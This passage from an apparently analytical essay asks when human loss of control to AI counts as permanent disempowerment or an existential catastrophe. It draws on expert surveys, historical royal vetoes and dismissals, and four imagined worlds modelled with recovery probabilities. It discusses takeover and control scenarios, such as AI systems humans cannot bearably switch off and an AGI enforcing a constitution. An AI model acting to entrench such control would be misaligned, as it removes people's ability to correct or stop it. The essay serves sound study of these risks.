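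Both AI Impacts questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of a 5 per cent answer refers to each. The questions also count disempowerment only if it is "similarly permanent and severe". A researcher who expected people to lose control for ever but live well might decide that this was less severe than extinction, and answer zero.

More recent forecasts avoid that ambiguity by leaving disempowerment out. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, Forecasting Research asked a panel of experts about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2 per cent if progress is slow. The veto world would not count as such a catastrophe, because nobody there dies of it. The panel also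 gave about a 25 per cent chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That forecast concerns control, but in a dictatorship at least one human still has a great deal of it.

### How much less is "drastically less"

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a smaller survey that asked about value instead. Its 44 respondents answered questions about how likely the future's overall value was to be "drastically less" than it could have been because of AI. The person who ran the survey said no respondent had found this confusing, but other readers who discussed the results disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. The survey's author would have counted a loss of 10 per cent of the future's value. One reader thought most people would take an existential catastrophe to mean losing about 90 per cent,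 and another could imagine calling a future with 90 per cent of its possible value a success.

Such differences can change an answer completely. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy all the future's value, a 20 per cent chance that it will destroy 40 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that it will destroy 8 per cent.

| "Drastically less" means losing at least | Her answer |
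|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 60% |
| 10 per cent | 30% |
| 50 per cent | 10% |
| 90 per cent | 10% |

The author had left the phrase vague because many AI catastrophes would destroy 98 per cent of the future's value or more, which makes the exact threshold irrelevant. That is reasonable for a takeover that kills everyone, but not for a world in which people lose control and stay comfortable, because the size of that loss is in dispute. The author later agreed that a number would have been better. A reader proposed asking what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost. This respondent would answer about 20 per cent, whatever threshold she had in mind.

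A survey about permanent disempowerment should ask separately how likely people are to lose practical control and how likely such a loss is to last. Two experts could both answer 5 per cent to the general AI Impacts question for different reasons. One might see a 5 per cent chance of extinction and no chance of disempowerment. The other might put extinction at 1 per cent and a loss of control at 40 per cent, and expect one such loss in ten to be permanent. The second expert would have good reason to spend heavily on trained staff and working backups, but these would do little to reduce the extinction risk that worries the first.

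## Applying the tests to real and imagined cases

Trained staff and working backups are worth paying for only if people might one day exercise a right they have not used for decades. Monarchs, governors and shareholders have long held such rights, and some have eventually tried to use them. The results help distinguish powers that have merely gone unused from those that cannot be used.

### Royal vetoes in Britain, Belgium and Luxembourg

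A bill needs the monarch's agreement, called royal assent, to become an Act of the British Parliament. According to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent*, the monarch still has the right to refuse, but assent is now a formality. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007) dates the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill on the Scottish militia.

Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, writes that George V very nearly revived the royal veto in 1914 by withholding assent from the Irish Home Rule Bill, but his ministers persuaded him not to. Queen Anne had refused assent on her ministers' advice, and lawyers still disagree about whether ministers could properly give such advice today. Barber (2013), in *Can Royal Assent Be Refused on the Advice of the Prime Minister?*, names several scholars who thought they could, and considers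 them mistaken. During the Brexit disputes, the signatories of a letter to The Times, which appears in Public Law for Everyone's *Royal Assent* (2019), called the idea unconstitutional. If ministers could give this advice and the monarch had to follow it, the veto would now belong to the ministers, so anyone asking whether it still works has to say who would be using it.

In March 1990, after Belgium's parliament had voted to decriminalise abortion, King Baudouin refused to sign the law. He wrote to the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that his conscience did not allow him to sign, but that it would be unacceptable for him to block democratic institutions, and he asked for a legal way round his refusal. Behrendt and Vrancken (2018) describe the solution in *L’article 93 de la Constitution belge et l’impossibilité de régner du Roi*. The constitution lets ministers exercise the king's powers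 if he is unable to reign, a rule whose drafters apparently had the madness of Britain's George III in mind. On 3 April, with Baudouin's consent, the ministers declared him unable to reign and signed the law themselves. Two days later the two chambers restored him by 254 votes to none, with 94 abstentions.

Behrendt and Vrancken point out that the Belgian constitution leaves it to the ministers to decide whether a king loses his powers, even against his will, although experts told the Los Angeles Times (*Belgian King Back on Throne but Future Remains in Doubt*) that he could lose them only through physical or mental incapacity. Behrendt and Vrancken also hold that the king has no legislative veto, and that his signature only certifies that parliament followed the correct procedure. Baudouin's refusal to sign delayed parliament by a few days.

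Luxembourg's parliament removed the monarch's power to block laws after he threatened to use it. JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch’s legislative role* (2008) reports that Grand Duke Henri said he would not approve a bill legalising euthanasia. Parliament then voted by 56 to 0, with one abstention, to amend the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval. Henri said he would approve the amendment.

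On the first of the five questions, Baudouin and Henri had a formal right but hardly any practical control, because politicians could bypass or abolish it. Baudouin's letter partly answers the second question, since it shows he did not think a king should be able to block parliament. The loss need not be permanent, because Luxembourg's parliament could restore the power by another amendment. But parliament has little reason to, so the change is probably a lock-in in the weaker sense, at least as long as the monarchy lasts. Few people would call the loss a catastrophe, because voters gained whatever control the grand duke lost.

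The opposite happened to Baudouin's father, Leopold III, who regained his rights but not his control. Ministers had declared him unable to reign in 1940, when he was a German prisoner of war. In a national vote in March 1950, 57.68 per cent of voters supported his return, and in July parliament restored his powers. Behrendt and Vrancken recount that large strikes broke out two days after he arrived in Belgium and three demonstrators died. Within ten days of his return, he agreed to hand his powers to his son.

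### The dismissal of an Australian government

Australia's governor-general represents the monarch and almost always follows the prime minister's advice, but also has reserve powers that can be used without it. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Could the dismissal occur again*, these powers come from convention rather than the text of the constitution, so people argue about their extent. By 1975 no governor-general had ever used them to dismiss a prime minister, and many Australians thought nobody would.

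That October, the opposition used its numbers in the Senate to hold up the government's budget and demanded an election. The prime minister, Gough Whitlam, refused to call one. Madden and Laing report in *The dismissal* that the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, obtained formal advice from the chief justice on 10 November that he had the right to dismiss the government. Kerr dismissed it the next day and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, in Whitlam's place. Fraser got the budget passed and won a landslide in the election a month later.

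Unlike the shipping board in the veto world, Kerr had a replacement prime minister ready the same day, and the senators who had been blocking the budget were willing to pass it for him. Whitlam's supporters were furious, but officials obeyed the new prime minister and voters then kept him in office.

The Museum of Australian Democracy's *Could the 1975 dismissal happen elsewhere?* describes three similar confrontations. In 1932 the governor of New South Wales dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang, and Lang's replacement won the next election easily. In 1834 William IV dismissed the British prime minister, Lord Melbourne, who won the next election. No British monarch since then has appointed a prime minister without parliament's consent. In 1926 Canada's governor general refused to give the prime minister, Mackenzie King, the election he had asked for, and King resigned but won the election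 that followed. In each case the governor or monarch could remove a leader at once, but the voters decided whether he returned to office.

A long period of disuse is therefore weak evidence that a power no longer works. Australia had been a federation for 74 years when Kerr used his. Disuse is evidence about how often someone will try to use a power, but the chance of success is a separate matter. Suppose a monarch has a 1 in 300 chance each year of refusing a bill and a 5 per cent chance of making the refusal stick. The veto would then change the law about once in 6,000 years. A governor-general with a 1 in 100 chance each year of acting and a 90 per cent chance of success would change the government about once in 110 years. Both powers could easily go unused for a century, but only the second would give its holder much control in a crisis.

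Australians changed their constitution afterwards. State governments had helped cause the deadlock by filling two Labor vacancies in the Senate with people from outside the party, and a referendum in 1977 ended that practice. The governor-general's powers did not change, so another dismissal remains possible.

### Shareholders who start to use their votes

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how control of large American companies had passed to managers as ownership spread among thousands of small shareholders. Someone with one vote in 10,000 gains almost nothing by studying the company's affairs. The shareholders keep the right to replace the board, but no individual shareholder has a good reason to organise the others to use it.

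A takeover can solve that problem because shareholders can sell their votes along with their shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share under its present managers and would be worth $130 under better ones. A bidder who offers $115 gives each shareholder a reason to sell, and still gains $15 a share by replacing the managers. An activist investor can solve the same problem with far fewer shares. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02 per cent of the oil company ExxonMobil, won three board seats by persuading much larger shareholders to vote with it.

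Shareholders could therefore have used their scattered votes, though they had not. To do so, they needed someone who would profit from bringing the votes together, and capable new managers. Baudouin, by contrast, could not use his right because his ministers could carry on without him, and Leopold could not use his because too many Belgians refused to accept him as king.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

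In the veto world, a takeover of the shipping company would not restore human management, because any new owner would also need AI to compete. No one could buy up the vetoes of ministers and heads of government the way a bidder buys shares, and if someone did collect them all, the result would be a dictatorship.

The monarchs also lost their power to other people. Belgians who disliked what their ministers did in 1990 could vote against them at the next election. When a ministry's AI system makes the decisions and stopping it would be too disruptive, no human gains the control that the minister loses.

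In all these cases, governments depended on human work, which gave ordinary people a say in the outcome. The strikers of 1950 could undo a decision of parliament because the country needed their work. According to the museum's account, the US government shutdown that began in December 2018 ended mainly because air traffic controllers called in sick after working without pay for a month. If AI systems had been doing the strikers' and the controllers' work, neither protest would have had much effect.

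Acting is also riskier in the veto world than it was for Kerr. He replaced a prime minister, but the officials who paid pensions and collected taxes kept working. In the veto world the AI does that work, so a minister who switches it off removes the whole staff. Kerr would have run a comparable risk only if he had dismissed the civil service with no one to replace it.

The principals of the veto world are better placed than Baudouin was in one respect. His ministers found a way around him within days, while the AI systems would stop if ordered to. The principals still need a bearable way to give that order, and the first two of the following worlds differ in whether they can find one.

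### Four imagined worlds

To compare the worlds, suppose that civilisation will last another million years, and that people could count on keeping control of it until the events described. Suppose also that if people regain control, they keep it. A future under human control is worth 100 and immediate extinction is worth 0. A way of regaining control counts as realistic if it has at least a 5 per cent chance of succeeding within the million years.

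**The treaty world** is the veto world with workable treaties that governments have not signed. Governments have agreed how to inspect one another's systems and have trained enough people to keep hospitals and ports running during a joint stop. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that they will sign. If they never did, the future would be worth 40, because people would live well but govern nothing important.

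Such a treaty might rely on AI for enforcement. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by aligning all their military and police AI systems with it, if each could verify that the other had done so. He thinks progress in understanding the inner workings of AI systems would make this possible in principle. The treaty could be temporary, and probably should be if it is meant to return control to people.

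**The stalled world** is the veto world without workable treaties. Life is the same in both, so a future without recovery is again worth 40. But the last people who could run a port by hand are retiring, and nobody is replacing them. The yearly chance of recovery starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks continuously at 5 per cent a year, so the total chance over all future time is about 2 per cent.

**The constitutional world** has a constitution that an AGI enforces. The AGI controls defence, AI development and space settlement, and people make all other laws. Two thirds of adults can amend any article, including the one that gives the AGI its job. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they vote to take back everything the AGI controls. If they never do, the future is worth 90.

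An amendment would have to change the AGI's safeguards as well as its orders. If engineers checked the AGI against an untouched original, they would have to update the original too. Otherwise, a lawful amendment could be mistaken for a fault and reversed.

Voters could also use the amending power to abolish it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that two thirds of adults vote to make the constitution unamendable. People are ten times as likely to take back control in any given year, so the chance that they make the constitution unamendable first is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

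In **the oligarchy**, 200 people command every AI system and have stopped ageing. Their chance of losing power or giving it up is 1 in 100 million a year, or about 1 per cent over the million years. If they keep it, the future is worth only 5. MacAskill gives reasons for such pessimism. He thinks people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that they would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them.

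| Test | Treaty world | Stalled world | Constitutional world | Oligarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly recovery chance | 1% | 0.1%, shrinking by 5% a year | 1 in 1,000 while amendment is possible | 1 in 100 million |
| Value if control never returns | 40 | 40 | 90 | 5 |
| Do people have practical control? | Only jointly, through a treaty | No | Yes, by a two-thirds vote | Only the 200 |
| Is the loss permanent? | No | Yes | No | Yes, for everyone else |
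| Lock-in: nobody can change it | No | Doubtful, since all principals could act together | No | No, since the 200 could resign |
| Lock-in: it very probably won't change | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catastrophe: extinction | No | No | No | No |
| Catastrophe: at least half the value actually lost | Almost certainly not | 98% likely | No | About 99% likely |
| Share of expected value lost | Under 0.01% | 59% | 1% | 95% |
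| Catastrophe: expected value, 50% threshold | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catastrophe: expected value, 90% threshold | No | No | No | Yes |
| Catastrophe: potential, if people acted as well as they could | No | No | No | No |

The expected-value test is the most informative here. The extinction test and the strictest test of potential each give the same result for all four worlds, including the oligarchy, where 8 billion people may live badly for a million years.

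In the stalled world, the expected value of the future is

0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 40 ≈ 41

which is a loss of 59 per cent. The result depends mostly on the 40. If a comfortable life without control were worth more than about 49, the stalled world would not be a catastrophe at either threshold, and if it were worth less than about 8, it would be one at both. The corresponding figures for the oligarchy are about 50 and 10. Once recovery is this unlikely, further argument about its exact probability matters much less than argument about how good life without control would be.

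A visitor could not tell the treaty world from the stalled world by watching daily life, because in both the shops are full and nobody uses the off switches. If she thought the two equally likely, the future would be worth about 71 on her evidence, a loss of 29 per cent, and she would not conclude at either threshold that a catastrophe had occurred. To learn more, she would have to look at the draft treaties and find out how many people could still run a port.

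The same signing ceremony would also have a different effect in each world. In the stalled world, it would raise the expected value of the future from about 41 to 100, which fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of an existential eucatastrophe. In the treaty world, it would change the expected value very little, because people were almost certain to sign eventually. The danger there is losing the treaty machinery, which would turn the treaty world into the stalled one. Greaves makes the general point that failing to reach a nearly certain good outcome can be a catastrophe, even though reaching it would not be a eucatastrophe.

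### Common errors

People often mistake a long loss of control for a permanent one. In the treaty world, the chance that governments will still not have signed is 37 per cent after one century and 13 per cent after two. Someone born in the third century of AI control might reasonably feel that it had always existed and always would, although it was almost certain to end. A loss can also be permanent from the start. On the first day in the stalled world, there is already a 98 per cent chance that people will never regain control.

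People also easily mistake legal power for practical power. Belgium's constitution in 1989 could be read as letting the king block a law. Australia's in 1974 did not list any reserve powers, yet the governor-general could remove the government. Both texts were poor guides because the result depended on what ministers, officials and voters would do when someone tried to use these powers.

Treating a low probability as an impossibility can make people give up too soon. Suppose the governments of the stalled world trained enough new staff to slow the yearly decline in the chance of recovery from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. The total chance of recovery would rise from about 2 to 4 per cent. The loss would still count as permanent by the 5 per cent standard, but the increase would be worth more than 10,000 years of civilisation under human control. The opposite mistake is to assume that the principals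 will act together some day because nothing prevents them.

A loss of control is not always a loss of value. Britain's monarchs lost their veto, and most people in Britain were better off for it. Someone who assigns a value of 70 to a comfortable future without control should conclude that the people of the stalled world are permanently disempowered but have not suffered an existential catastrophe. Human control does not guarantee a good future either. The oligarchy is worth the least of the four, even though humans control everything in it.
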